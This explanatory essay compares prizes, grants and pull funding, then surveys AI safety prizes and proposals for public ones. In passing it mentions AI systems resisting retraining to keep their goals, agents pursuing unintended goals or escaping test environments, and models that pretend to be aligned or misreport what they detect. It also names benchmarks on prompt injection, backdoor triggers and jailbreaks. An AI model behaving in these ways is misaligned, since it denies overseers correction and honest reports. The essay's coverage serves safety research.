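A sponsor who awards a grant has to guess who will succeed. Applicants know more about their own chances than the sponsor does, and they all have a reason to sound confident. With a prize, the sponsor only has to recognise success. Delaney argues in *AI safety prizes* that prizes therefore suit problems where nobody can predict the winner and a solution is easy to check. A mathematical proof is much easier to check than to find, while judging a policy idea can be harder than having it. If one team is obviously the best, the sponsor can fund it directly.

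Patents also reward results, but customers supply the money. The inventor can keep competitors out for a fixed period and charge more, so some people who would have bought the product at cost go without. Williams reviews the theory in *Innovation Inducement Prizes*. If the government knows what an invention would cost and be worth, a prize can pay the inventor without pricing anyone out. If inventors know more than the government, patents are probably better, because a firm that expects few customers will drop the project on its own.

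That advantage of patents disappears when the people who benefit from an invention aren't the ones who buy it. A patent on a way to prevent a rare catastrophe would earn little if no customer wanted to pay for it. Prizes have a limit too, because a sponsor can't set a goal for a discovery that nobody has thought of yet. Williams finds wide agreement that grants are better for basic research.

### The entrant's calculation

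A team that cares only about the money will enter if its chance of winning, multiplied by the prize, exceeds the cost of the work. Suppose a sponsor offers $10 million, ten equally good teams could compete at a cost of $2 million each, and one of the entrants is certain to succeed.

| Teams that enter | Each team's chance | Expected winnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $5 million | $3 million |
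| 5 | 20% | $2 million | none |
| 10 | 10% | $1 million | −$1 million |

If all ten entered, each would expect to lose $1 million, so they won't all enter. At most five will, and five would together spend as much as the prize is worth. To attract all ten, the sponsor would have to offer $20 million. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone met the goal, the prize would have to be $40 million.

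The same calculation shows how a prize makes use of private information. A team with an unusually good idea may put its chance at 40%. Its expected winnings are then $4 million, so it will enter even against nine rivals. The sponsor doesn't have to find this team or believe its claims. Teams that overrate themselves will enter too, but they lose their own money.

Some good teams can't afford to enter. A team with a 40% chance of winning will probably lose the $2 million it spends, which a large company can bear but a university group probably can't. Having to wait for the prize makes this worse. If the prize is three years away and investors want a return of 20% a year, $10 million is worth only $5.8 million today, enough to attract two of the equal teams instead of five. Delaney suggests that donors whose investments are growing fast should prefer to pay later. A reader replied that this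 helps only if the entrants' own money would grow more slowly than the donors'.

One remedy is to combine push and pull funding. The sponsor could give each of the ten teams $1 million towards its costs and keep the prize at $10 million. All ten would then break even, with half as much at risk. The total of $20 million is the same as for the larger prize, but the sponsor would spend $10 million of it even if nobody succeeded.

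Teams may also enter for reasons other than the prize money. In 2004 the Ansari X Prize paid $10 million to the first private team to launch a craft that could carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres, twice within two weeks. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) notes that 26 teams spent more than $100 million in total. They spent an average of nearly $4 million each, although a one-in-26 chance of the prize was worth less than $0.4 million. The teams may have wanted publicity or a start in a new business, or they may have been too optimistic.

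In *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation?*, Kudymowa, Tsai and Hird (2022) guessed that the average large prize attracts two to ten times its value in private money. Not all of this is a gain, because some teams would have spent the money anyway.

Competing teams also repeat each other's work, though this isn't always wasteful. If each of five teams has an independent 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 83%. But if all five have to build the same $500,000 test equipment, $2 million of that spending is unnecessary. Sharing would reduce this duplication, but a team that shares an early result may help a rival win the prize. Williams cites several authors who expect grants to lead to more sharing than prizes do. Delaney proposes smaller prizes for partial results and promising failures, on condition that the winners share their findings.

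### Writing the rules and judging the winner

In 1992 a group of electric utilities offered $30 million for an energy-efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool won on the technical requirements a year later, but most of the money depended on selling at least 250,000 units by 1997. Williams reports that sales fell short, which many people blamed on the high price, and that Whirlpool never received the prize. Without the sales condition, the utilities would have paid for a refrigerator that few people wanted.

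Rules can also demand too much. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and give immediate results that health workers could interpret after two hours of training. Nobody claimed the money. The prize may have had too many requirements or offered too little for meeting them, and we can't tell which from one unclaimed prize.

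Even a numerical goal can leave the judges with a difficult decision. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree, or thirty geographical miles. On its first official voyage, to Jamaica, John Harrison's watch H4 gave a longitude less than one mile out, according to the Naval Historical Society of Australia. But the law also required the method to be "practicable and useful" in general. In its minutes, the Board of Longitude called the watch "an Invention of considerable Utility to the Public" but not yet as useful as the law required. It granted Harrison £2,500 and asked for another trial.

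The watch did well again on a voyage to Barbados, and the Board set new terms. Royal Museums Greenwich's *Proposal by the Board of Longitude to pay John Harrison* lists £7,500 for Harrison explaining how the watch worked and handing over his timekeepers, and £10,000 once other timekeepers had passed a trial. With the earlier £2,500, the total was £20,000. The Harrisons thought that they had already earned the full sum and that the Board had changed the rules, according to Royal Museums Greenwich's *Who was John Harrison?* The watch then performed poorly in a ten-month test at Greenwich, and Harrison disputed the results. He received another £8,750 in 1773, but nobody won the main prize, according to the Royal Naval Association's *From wooden clocks to a global Royal Navy* (2021).

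The Board's worry was reasonable, since one accurate watch is of little use to a navy if nobody can make another. But a sponsor who wants a design that others can reproduce should say so at the start. If it adds conditions after someone succeeds, entrants have less reason to trust its next prize.

It is hard to tell how much the longitude prize sped up the invention of an accurate sea watch, because there was only one such prize and no similar problem without a prize to compare it with. *Prizes, patents and the search for longitude* (Burton and Nicholas, 2017) argues that the prize drew in key inventors, that progress payments helped them fund research, and that patents encouraged them to disclose their designs. An earlier draft with the same title (Nicholas, 2015) found that the timing of those payments had no systematic effect on entry or patents.

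### Other ways to pay for results

Inducement prizes are one of several kinds of pull funding. The kinds differ mainly in when the sponsor pays.

| Type | When the sponsor pays | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement prize | When an entrant reaches a goal announced in advance | Entrants have to finance the work |
| Milestone payments | As an entrant completes each stage | The sponsor may pay for early stages of a project that later fails |
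| Advance market commitment | For each unit of a product that meets a specification | The sponsor has to choose the right price and quantity |
| Retroactive award | After the work, without having set a goal | Researchers have to guess what the judges will value |
| Bounty | Each time someone delivers a stated kind of result, such as a security flaw | People may look for many small results and ignore harder ones |

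Milestone payments can be simple. Crawford and Wulkan (2021), in *Federal Prize Competitions*, describe a US government contest for a health app that split its $75,000 grand prize into $35,000 paid at once and $40,000 paid after a successful pilot.

Retroactive awards, such as the Nobel Prizes, can reward discoveries that no sponsor could have described beforehand. Kudymowa and colleagues found better evidence for these awards than for inducement prizes. In one study, topics that won a scientific prize later attracted more publications and more new researchers. In another, which Williams also describes, mostly honorary awards in Japan in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries increased patents by about 30%.

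### A century of prizes for farm machinery

The number of prizes won doesn't show whether prizes work. Williams notes that entrants had won nearly all of about 200 prizes listed by the consultancy McKinsey, but somebody might have met the same goals without a prize. Sponsors often choose goals that researchers are already pursuing, so the prize may only bring the result forward, though that can still be worthwhile. If a result is worth $30 million a year to the public, a $10 million prize pays for itself by bringing it forward four months.

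By 2022 Kudymowa and colleagues had found only one study that established an effect of inducement prizes on patents, Brunt and colleagues' work on the Royal Agricultural Society of England. The society held yearly shows with prizes for new machinery. Between 1839 and 1939 it received 15,032 entries and gave 1,986 awards.

The society announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines, for instance by harvesting on a working farm. The judges could withhold a prize. In 1877 they decided that no sheaf-binding machine deserved the gold medal, and a year later they gave it to an improved machine by the American Cyrus McCormick. In 1852 the society offered £1,000 for a substitute for guano, an expensive imported fertiliser, but Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists no winner.

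If the society offered more prizes for machinery that was already improving quickly, prizes and patents would rise together even if the prizes had no effect. But from 1856 to 1872, it rotated the prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed three-year schedule. Invention is unlikely to have followed the same schedule by chance, so these years provide the best evidence on whether the prizes had an effect.

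| Change in the prizes on offer | Entries, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | 7% more | less than 1% more |
| One more medal | 12% more | 8% more |
| One more gold medal | 53% more | 12% to 16% more |

Over the whole century, the prizes had no statistically significant effect on patents. The gold-medal results are based on only 16 medals, and the effect on entries shrinks after accounting for prize money.

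Medals apparently had more effect than cash prizes, but the average cash prize covered only about a third of the price of one winning machine, while a medal was advertising that could help sell many. This result doesn't show that large cash prizes fail, or that a medal would motivate someone with nothing to sell. In a randomised experiment that Williams describes, more than 500 programmers worked for ten days on a NASA problem, and offering a $1,000 prize nearly doubled their performance.

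The prizes might have drawn inventors away from other machinery without increasing invention overall. Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched to whichever machines had prizes that year. In the published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012) were more cautious and wrote that such switching explains part of the increase. Inventors may also have saved their ideas for a year when that kind of machine had prizes, or taken out patents to stop rivals at the show from copying them. The fixed schedule separates the effect of the prizes from existing trends quite well, but it doesn't show how many patents were for inventions that would have come later anyway.

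Prizes may also fail to attract the inventions with the highest market value. *Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes offered by the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors of marketable products usually took out patents instead. The society at first refused to give prizes for patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between the two. This might not matter to a sponsor who wants results that the market doesn't reward.

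### The pneumococcal vaccine commitment

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a set quantity of a product at a set price if the product meets a specification. Sponsors can use it for a product that nobody has invented yet or for one that is close to market. It can encourage a company to build a large enough factory as well as to do research. Once a company has built a vaccine factory, buyers can push the price down, because the company will accept anything above its running costs. A company that expects this will build too small a factory, or none, unless buyers agree on a price first.

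In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year in developing countries. Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who helped design the scheme, explain it in *Advance Market Commitments* (2020). The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 30 million a year for ten years would receive 15% of the fund, or $225 million, as a subsidy on its first doses. Apart from the subsidy, it could charge no more than $3.50 a dose. If the subsidy had not been tied to capacity, a single supplier with a small factory could have slowly collected the whole fund.

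By 2018 nearly half the children in the 73 eligible countries were receiving the vaccine, and Kremer and colleagues report an estimate of 700,000 lives saved. The $1.5 billion commitment cost about $2,100 per life saved if it was responsible for all of those lives, and about $21,000 if it was responsible for a tenth of them.

Few dispute that the commitment did not produce the vaccines. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) notes that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on the market since 2000. Pfizer and GSK, which received 82% of the money, were already developing newer versions for rich countries when donors created the scheme, according to Development Today's *MSF on Gavi's revisionist history*. The final evaluation by Gavi, the vaccine alliance that ran the scheme, also found no evidence that the scheme sped up new vaccine development. The scheme is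 therefore poor evidence that pull funding leads to inventions.

The evidence that the commitment sped up delivery is stronger. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with one for rotavirus, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. In eligible countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. At the rotavirus vaccine's slower rate, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

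But the two vaccines differed in other ways. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* mentions other programmes that promoted the pneumococcal vaccine and a strong recommendation from the World Health Organization, and concludes that faster adoption can't be credited to the commitment alone. Kremer and colleagues also acknowledge that they lack a valid comparison. They argue that the vaccine was so cost-effective that even a small chance of faster adoption would justify the scheme.

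The critics also object to the price. MSF argues that the companies earned more than was needed to get them to take part, and that they still expanded production too slowly, which left an estimated 26 million children without access to the vaccine. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less. However, the donors didn't know this in advance, and offering too little could have led to many more deaths than the savings would have prevented. They calculate that $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if there was at least a 4% chance that the companies would refuse the lower price, though that threshold depends on how else the donors would have used the savings.

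### Competitions run by American agencies

Crawford and Wulkan, writing for the research centre CSET, examined 814 competitions that American federal agencies held between 2010 and 2020. The agencies offered about $243 million in total, or 0.02% of federal spending on research and development. The average was roughly $300,000 per competition. Seventy-one of the competitions, with $21 million in prizes, concerned AI. One of these offered $20,000 for software to check licence agreements for unacceptable terms, and the agency was able to license all three winning programs.

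Crawford and Wulkan think that agencies should hold more competitions. Their evidence is mostly what agencies reported about their own contests, with no comparison to similar problems that had no prize. It shows that small prizes can attract usable work, but not that the work wouldn't have been done without a prize.

The best-known examples are the driverless vehicle races held by DARPA, the American military's research agency. In 2004 no vehicle finished the course, and DARPA kept its $1 million. A year later five teams finished, and the fastest won $2 million. Comparing the two races can't show how much of this large improvement was due to the prize, because the teams had also had another year to work and had learned from the first race. It also can't show what DARPA could have achieved by giving the same money in grants. Delaney credits the races with bringing varied talent into the field,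 which could have been valuable even if nobody had finished.

In DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, computers competed to find and repair software flaws without human help. The agency gave each of seven finalists $750,000 to build a system, and the team behind the winning system, Mayhem, received $2 million in 2016. The Department of Defense later awarded contracts worth $8 million and $45 million to develop and deploy Mayhem. A team that foresaw such contracts had a much stronger reason to enter than the prize alone. Mayhem also built on years of earlier research, so it was only partly a result of the contest.

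Williams recommends that agencies run experiments to find out what their prizes achieve. An agency could list 40 suitable problems, offer prizes for a random 20, and two years later compare progress on the problems with and without prizes. It would also have to ask entrants what they had worked on before, because some of the difference might come from researchers leaving the other 20 problems to compete for the prizes.

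## The record of prizes for AI safety

Sponsors have offered prizes for AI safety since at least 2017. Most of the prizes have been small and paid for ideas or for tests of AI models. In several contests, the judges did not give out the largest awards because no entry was good enough.

### Prizes for ideas

The AI Alignment Prize paid for writing on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its organisers, Zvi Mowshowitz, Vladimir Slepnev and Paul Christiano, planned to give away $5,000. *AI alignment prize winners and next round* (2018) reports that they received over 40 entries in two months and raised the total to $15,000 for six winners. That is less than $400 per entry, so few people can have entered for the money alone.

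Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center, which in early 2022 offered prizes for a more specific problem called eliciting latent knowledge. Suppose an AI system guards a diamond, and a thief takes it and leaves a photograph of it in front of the security camera. The system may have detected that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the camera still think it is there. The problem is to train the system to report what it has detected. Rewarding answers that people judge correct may not be enough, because a system that reports whatever a person watching the camera would believe gets the same reward in every case people can check.

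The centre had already published a list of counterexamples, meaning plausible cases where a training method would produce the wrong kind of system. To win, an entrant had to propose a method that survived all of them, so that the judges needed a new counterexample to break it. Of the 197 proposals the centre received, 32 won prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and another 24 received honourable mentions worth $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. No proposal won the maximum of $50,000 or solved the problem.

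The rule let the centre pay for partial progress on a problem that nobody could fully solve. But judging took almost as much skill as entering, since a bad proposal would pass if the judges failed to think of a case where it didn't work. Few sponsors could run such a contest without hiring the researchers who already knew the problem best.

Later that year, *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* (2022) introduced a contest aimed at newcomers. It required no experience and offered up to $100,000 for work on either goal misgeneralisation or corrigibility. Goal misgeneralisation happens when a system learns a goal that matches the intended one during training but differs from it elsewhere. Corrigibility is an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. The organisers received 118 entries and awarded seven main prizes of $5,000 to $16,000 and five honourable mentions of $1,000.

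The organisers had warned that most prizes would be below $20,000, so the result was no surprise. Entrants wrote 500-word essays, which about ten students judged first. A researcher who had worked on corrigibility for years welcomed the attention but doubted that this format could produce real progress. The organisers also wanted to raise awareness of alignment research, and short essays suit that aim better. To find out whether the contest worked, someone would have to check how many entrants were still working on alignment a few years later.

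Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for arguments that might change its mind about AI. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists prizes of $50,000, $37,500 and $25,000. According to *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, the judges looked for essays that uncovered or clarified considerations that changed their beliefs, and they did not endorse everything in the winning entries. This is a fair test of whether an essay was useful to the sponsor, but it depends on what the judges already believed. An essay that told them something they already knew would lose, even if it was correct and new to most other people.

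That contest replaced one by the Future Fund, which had offered far larger prizes and closed in November 2022 when its backer, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, collapsed. Open Philanthropy accepted essays published from September 2022 onwards, so people who had written for the Future Fund could still enter their work. Most contests would have no such replacement if their sponsor failed, so a team that spends a year working towards a prize has to consider whether the sponsor will still be able to pay.

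### Prizes for tests and examples

Prize entries are easier to judge when someone can run them on a computer. In 2022, a group of researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks matter for safety because they show faults that developers will not remove just by building bigger models. In one winning task, models were told to finish the saying "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy". Larger models were more likely to write "fonder" instead, because they had memorised the saying better.

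The organisers had $250,000 to give: a grand prize of $100,000, up to five prizes of $20,000 and up to ten of $5,000. They received more than 90 entries over two rounds and awarded eleven of the $5,000 prizes, one more than planned, and none of the others. To win a larger prize, an entry had to show the effect strongly across different families of models and include a convincing argument that the failure would matter in the real world. No entry met both requirements.

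The sponsors therefore kept nearly four-fifths of the prize money, as they should when a prize produces modest results. Performance recovered on six of the eleven winning tasks when researchers at Google tried a larger model, so the failures on those tasks were temporary. The contest was still useful because it supplied the tasks the researchers used to discover this.

A later bounty paid for examples of AI agents pursuing unintended goals. Each contributor submitted a prompt and a self-contained computing environment, and the organisers ran an agent in it. A language model searched the records for likely cases, and people then examined every example. The rules excluded scenarios that relied on impossible events, such as an agent deleting calendar entries it had no access to. Nine of the 295 submissions won. Running each entry showed whether the agent did what the contributor claimed, but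 people still had to decide whether the behaviour counted as misaligned.

The non-profit Center for AI Safety ran SafeBench, a prize competition for benchmarks, with money from Schmidt Sciences. Benchmarks are standard tests that let researchers compare models. According to the center's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* (2025), SafeBench attracted nearly one hundred entries and paid out its full $250,000. A panel judged how clearly each benchmark assessed safety, how much good would come from progress on it, and how easy the results were to evaluate.

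| Winning benchmark | What it tests | Award |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Solving 40 professional hacking exercises | $50,000 |
| AgentDojo | Whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in data it reads | $50,000 |
| BackdoorLLM | Attacks that plant hidden triggers in a model | $50,000 |
| CVE-Bench | Exploiting 40 critical flaws in real web applications | $20,000 |
| JailBreakV | Resisting harmful requests made with text and images | $20,000 |
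| Poser | Detecting models that only pretend to be aligned | $20,000 |
| Situational Awareness Dataset | What a model knows about itself and its circumstances | $20,000 |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in instructions for biology experiments | $20,000 |

Some of the winners were already in use by the time of the award. The American and British government AI safety institutes and Anthropic had used Cybench to evaluate frontier models, and the American institute had used AgentDojo to study how attackers take over agents. But a benchmark can quickly become too easy. In early 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model solved nearly every Cybench exercise, so the test could no longer distinguish that model from a more dangerous one.

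Institutions were using Cybench before it won, so the $50,000 can't have caused that use. Announcing the contest might have encouraged Cybench's developers to build it, but the money was small for the work involved. If 100 teams competed for $250,000, each could expect $2,500 on average, while a benchmark with hundreds of test cases can take several people months. Most entrants probably wanted a publication anyway, and the prize gave them a reason to make the result easier for others to use.

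Four of the eight winners (Cybench, CVE-Bench, the Situational Awareness Dataset and BioLP-bench) measure abilities that could make a model more dangerous, so a higher score can mean greater risk.

AI companies and others also run bounties and contests that pay people for getting past a model's safeguards. The faults they find still have to be fixed, and Basilowski (2024) points out in *How Governments Can Leverage AI Safety Bounties* that correcting a misaligned model is much harder than fixing a software bug, which developers can usually do quickly.

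### The AI Cyber Challenge

The largest government contest in this area was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA ran from 2023 to 2025 with ARPA-H, its counterpart for health. Teams built AI systems to find and fix security flaws in widely used open-source software without human help, and the contest paid for fixes as well as discoveries. This work makes other software safer rather than AI itself, but the contest is the best example of what a large prize can achieve when success is easy to check.

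The agencies paid the $29.5 million in prizes in stages. Seven small companies received $1 million each to prepare, and the seven finalists received $2 million each after the semifinal in 2024. At the final in August 2025, Team Atlanta won $4 million, Trail of Bits $3 million and Theori $1.5 million. The agencies had therefore paid about 70% of the money before the final. These early payments, like those in DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, let in teams that could not have financed two years of work in the hope of winning.

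The organisers planted flaws in real programs, so they knew what there was to find. They could also test a repair automatically by checking that the attack now failed and the program still worked.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws found | 22 | 54 |
| Planted flaws repaired | 15 | 43 |

In the final, the systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11 of them. DARPA put the average cost of a task at $152, which covers running the systems but not building them. The whole purse divided by the 54 repairs in the final comes to about $546,000 per repair, so the contest was worthwhile only if people kept using the tools.

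To encourage adoption, the organisers required finalists to release their systems as open-source software, and four of the seven did so on the day of the final. DARPA and ARPA-H then added $1.4 million for teams that got the technology into software used in critical infrastructure. Both measures address the problem with the 1992 refrigerator prize, whose winner met the technical goal but sold too few refrigerators.

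The improvement between the two rounds is a poor measure of what the prize achieved, as it was with DARPA's driverless vehicle races. The programs were different, and the teams used commercial language models that had become much better at programming. A comparison with security teams that used the same models but did not compete would have been more informative.

### Rewards for finished work on corrigibility

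All of these contests set a task beforehand. In 2026 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began to give retroactive awards for work on corrigibility. He manages a small fund started with money from the donor Peter McCluskey. Harms gave $27,000 to six researchers in July. He added $48,000 in September, bringing the total to about two dozen winners in roughly a dozen teams (Harms, 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work*). He hoped to give more than $60,000 in December.

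The highest award shown in his announcement, $14,000, went to Rubi Hudson for *Corrigibility Transformation*. The paper addresses the problem that an AI system that has only partly learned the right goal may resist further training, because changing its goal would stop it from achieving the current one. Hudson's method modifies nearly any goal so that a system pursuing it accepts such changes, without making the system worse at its task. Part of the method is to have the system predict the reward it would get if it could prevent the change at no cost. Harms considered the paper perhaps the clearest advance of the past year, though not a huge leap.

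His post also features *Agents Gone ROGUE*, a benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It gives agents ordinary computer tasks in which finishing the job conflicts with letting people interrupt or correct them.

Harms decides alone, although the organisation that houses the fund must approve each payment. He does not give money to himself, his family or anyone at MIRI. He also passed over well-known thinkers, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Christiano, in favour of less established people actively working on the subject. These choices are reasonable for a small fund, but a researcher could hardly have predicted them, and Harms describes the awards as more ad hoc than he would like. Relying on a single judge could also encourage researchers to agree with him. Harms set one award aside for a critic of corrigibility, and says in the comments on *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026)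 that he would reward a good argument against researching it at all.

An award for work finished before the fund existed can only encourage later work, either by leading other researchers to expect similar awards or by helping the winner continue. The $75,000 comes to about $3,000 per researcher, and someone who thought they had a one-in-ten chance of a $14,000 award would value that chance at $1,400. For this reason, Harms wants the awards to become regular, predictable and large.

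Readers of the forum LessWrong argued about the same problem after an earlier alignment contest. One objected to rewarding a 67-page paper that its author had begun before the contest. Another replied that judges should reward quality, because favouring work that would not otherwise have happened is hard to do without strange side effects. Researchers could, for example, learn to hide how far along a project was. The reply is convincing for a regular award, since paying for quality every year gives people a reason to aim for it, but a single award mostly gives money to people who have already done the work.

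### Paying for inspections of labs

None of these sponsors paid a frontier lab to behave differently. In October 2026 the public-benefit organisation SFC announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for "independently supervised and peer-assisted" (ISPA) safety inspections, in which labs help to check each other. *公益组织SFC设立ISPA前沿AI实验室互审奖金* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews, describes the terms. The inspections cover dangers that arise before a company releases a model, such as theft of the model or an AI agent escaping its test environment.

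The investor Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million. He will also add $1 for every $2 that others give, up to another $5 million. If other donors contributed $10 million, the total would reach $20 million.

An inspection involves three parties:

- The independent supervisor is a non-governmental organisation with experience of auditing AI. It starts the inspection, has the main responsibility for it and acts for the public.
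- The peer assistant is another frontier lab, which the supervisor hires as a contractor. It contributes expert staff, computing power and AI systems, so that the inspection can cover more and go deeper.
- The inspected lab agrees to the inspection in order to improve its safety and earn trust.

If two labs inspect each other, they swap the roles of inspector and inspected, and each inspection needs a supervisor. Only non-governmental organisations can receive the prize money.

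The scheme addresses an externality between labs. If an AI system escapes from one lab or someone steals it, the damage may fall on the public and on other labs, so a competitor has its own reason to want the inspection done well. A competitor may also be a better inspector than most auditors, because a lab that has contained its own agents knows where containment fails and has the chips to run thousands of attempted escapes.

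A competitor could also misuse the role to learn how the other lab trains its models, or exaggerate a problem to try to delay a release. Two labs that inspect each other might be lenient, each expecting the same in return. The supervisor can limit these risks by keeping the final judgement for itself and giving the peer narrow tasks, such as trying to break out of a copy of the test environment. But if the supervisor depends on the peer's experts to understand the findings, its independence offers less protection.

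The $20 million prize is small for a frontier lab. In Gan's race scenario, a lasting delay would cost OpenAI more than $1 billion a day at its reported valuation, so the prize would cover about 25 minutes. It can pay for auditors' salaries and extra tests, but it is too small to get a lab to accept an inspection that would delay its next model. It will work only if labs already want the inspections, or want to be seen to accept them, and the remaining obstacle is that nobody has organised or paid for them.

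AI companies may take some safety measures without a prize. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's released models in 2025 without one. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the heads of frontier companies have since committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. It recommends that these evaluators work continuously, examine how a company monitors and restricts its own internal agents, and publish detailed reports at least quarterly. The six companies in the White House Accord have also agreed to appoint outside auditors by the end of December.

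These commitments make it easier for ISPA to start, but they also make it harder to tell what ISPA adds. A useful measure would be the number of serious flaws the peer lab found after the company's own team and its ordinary auditor had finished looking. If the peer lab found none in several inspections, and the supervisor had chosen what to examine, the money would do more good elsewhere.

### How the prizes compare with grants

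Contests with objective tests of success could handle large sums, while those that depended on judgement stayed small.

| Contest | Money | Entries | How judges decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge (2022) | $274,000 paid | 197 | They look for a counterexample |
| Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–23) | $55,000 paid of $250,000 | More than 90 | They test models of different sizes, then assess importance |
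| SafeBench (2025) | $250,000 paid | Nearly 100 | A panel assesses usefulness |
| AI Cyber Challenge (2023–25) | $29.5 million in prizes | 7 finalists | They run attacks and repairs on software |
| Corrigibility awards (2026) | $75,000 paid by September | No entry needed | One person assesses quality |
| ISPA (2026) | $5 million to $20 million offered | Not yet known | A supervisor carries out an inspection |

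ISPA would be the exception, since it offers millions for something no automatic test can check. New contests still rely on judgement too. For example, Cambridge Digital Minds' *Inter-AI Morality Prize* offers a first prize of $20,000 for research on how AI systems treat one another, with a deadline of May 2027.

Grants for AI safety are much larger than most of these purses. The British government's AI Security Institute has announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project and says the project's total funding has reached £27 million, more than 100 times SafeBench's purse. A single grant to an organisation called Resolution was worth $160 million, about three times the combined purses of all the contests in the table, counting ISPA at its maximum.

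Harms's fund allows a closer comparison of prizes and grants, because the same person gave both for the same subject in the same year. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* gives his reasons for using prizes: they reward results a funder can already see, may produce more research per dollar by encouraging many people to try, spare researchers from writing an application, and draw attention to good work.

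For the grants, Harms read over 100 applications that asked for about $2.5 million in total, according to his *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1* (2026). He could fund only eight, with $132,000, though he thought many of the others deserved money. If each application took about three hours to write, the applicants spent about 300 hours in total, more than 90% of it on applications that were not funded.

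The grants reached people the prizes would have missed, including a student, a robotics company founder who was changing careers, and a palliative-care doctor who asked for only $1,500. Most of the grantees could not have worked for months without pay in the hope of a prize. Harms admits there is a good chance that many of them won't produce much of importance, but he wanted to bring outsiders into the field.

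Prizes can also correct a funder's mistakes. Harms was embarrassed to have missed Hudson's paper when it appeared in 2025. A year later he awarded it a prize and gave Hudson's new research group a $20,000 grant to continue. He intends grants and prizes to work together, with a grant to start a project and a prize if it turns out well.

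## Proposals for publicly funded safety prizes

Private donors have funded most safety prizes so far, and the sums have usually been small. Several writers want governments to offer more. Depending on the proposal, a prize would reward a solution to the alignment problem, a measured improvement in a model, a new piece of hardware, or careful behaviour by a company.

### One large prize for aligning advanced AI

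The Strategist's *How to win the artificial general intelligence race and not end humanity*, published by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in 2023, proposes that Australia create a fund of at least A$100 million (about US$65 million) for the first team in the world to align AGI safely. A government body would oversee a board, which would work with researchers to write the conditions for winning. The article models the fund on the Clay Mathematics Institute's prizes for famous unsolved problems.

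Until someone won, the board would invest the money and aim for a return of 4% to 5% a year above inflation. It would spend only that return, $4 million to $5 million a year, on smaller awards for incremental research and on doctoral students, so the fund would keep its value. These yearly awards might achieve more than the main prize because they would start early, they would not require anyone to decide whether alignment was solved, and each year's total would be more than ten times what SafeBench paid out.

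The article presents the fund as part of a plan to keep democracies ahead of China. The plan also includes recruiting AI researchers from abroad, restricting China's access to advanced technology and letting regulators stop exceptionally risky projects. The fund could help with recruitment by drawing researchers to Australia. But it would do little to preserve democracies' lead in AI models, because Chinese labs could use a published solution as easily as American ones. This is an advantage for safety, since a Chinese system that escaped control could also harm Australians.

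### Payments for safety milestones

In their brief for the German research institute ZEW, Rehse, Valet and Walter propose that the European Union pay for progress on AI safety in stages. They argue that developers bear too little of the cost of safety failures, and that the EU restricts and penalises unsafe AI but hardly rewards anyone for making it safer. Its Large AI Grand Challenge, for example, did not focus on safety.

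The programme would work as follows:

1. A board of experts advises on a series of milestones, each combining a level of safety with other measures of performance.
2. Testers try to make a model misbehave, for instance by getting it to make false statements when the user has asked for facts. Other people check how often they succeed.
3. Members of the public compare answers from anonymous models, which shows whether the safer model is still useful.
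4. The first developer to reach a milestone receives a fixed payment. The others can compete for the next milestone, which pays more.

One hope behind safety prizes is that developers will find methods that improve safety as predictably as extra data and computing power improve performance. Predictable performance gains helped AI companies raise billions of dollars because investors could see what more money would buy.

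Under the brief's proposal, the EU would set the sum by asking a random selection of developers for the smallest reward that would make them try to reach the milestone first. Developers have a reason to exaggerate, so the EU would also ask what they would pay for an AI chip. Each would then have to buy chips at the price named by another developer that had asked for a similar reward.

Suppose developers with expensive plans need €80 million and would pay €30,000 for a chip, while those with cheap plans need €20 million and would pay €20,000. A developer with a cheap plan that claimed to need €80 million would have to pay €10,000 too much for each chip. This deters lying only if developers must buy enough chips. If lying had a 10% chance of raising the reward by €10 million, and the developer had a one-in-four chance of winning, the lie would be worth €250,000, so the developer would have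 to buy more than 25 chips for honesty to be more profitable. Developers could also agree among themselves to give high answers, a risk the paper acknowledges.

The brief's only provision on intellectual property is an optional rule that winners release their models as open source. The rule would let any developer use the winning method, but a frontier lab would probably not give away its best model for a prize. Without the rule, the winner could keep the method secret, and the EU would have paid to make one company's model safer.

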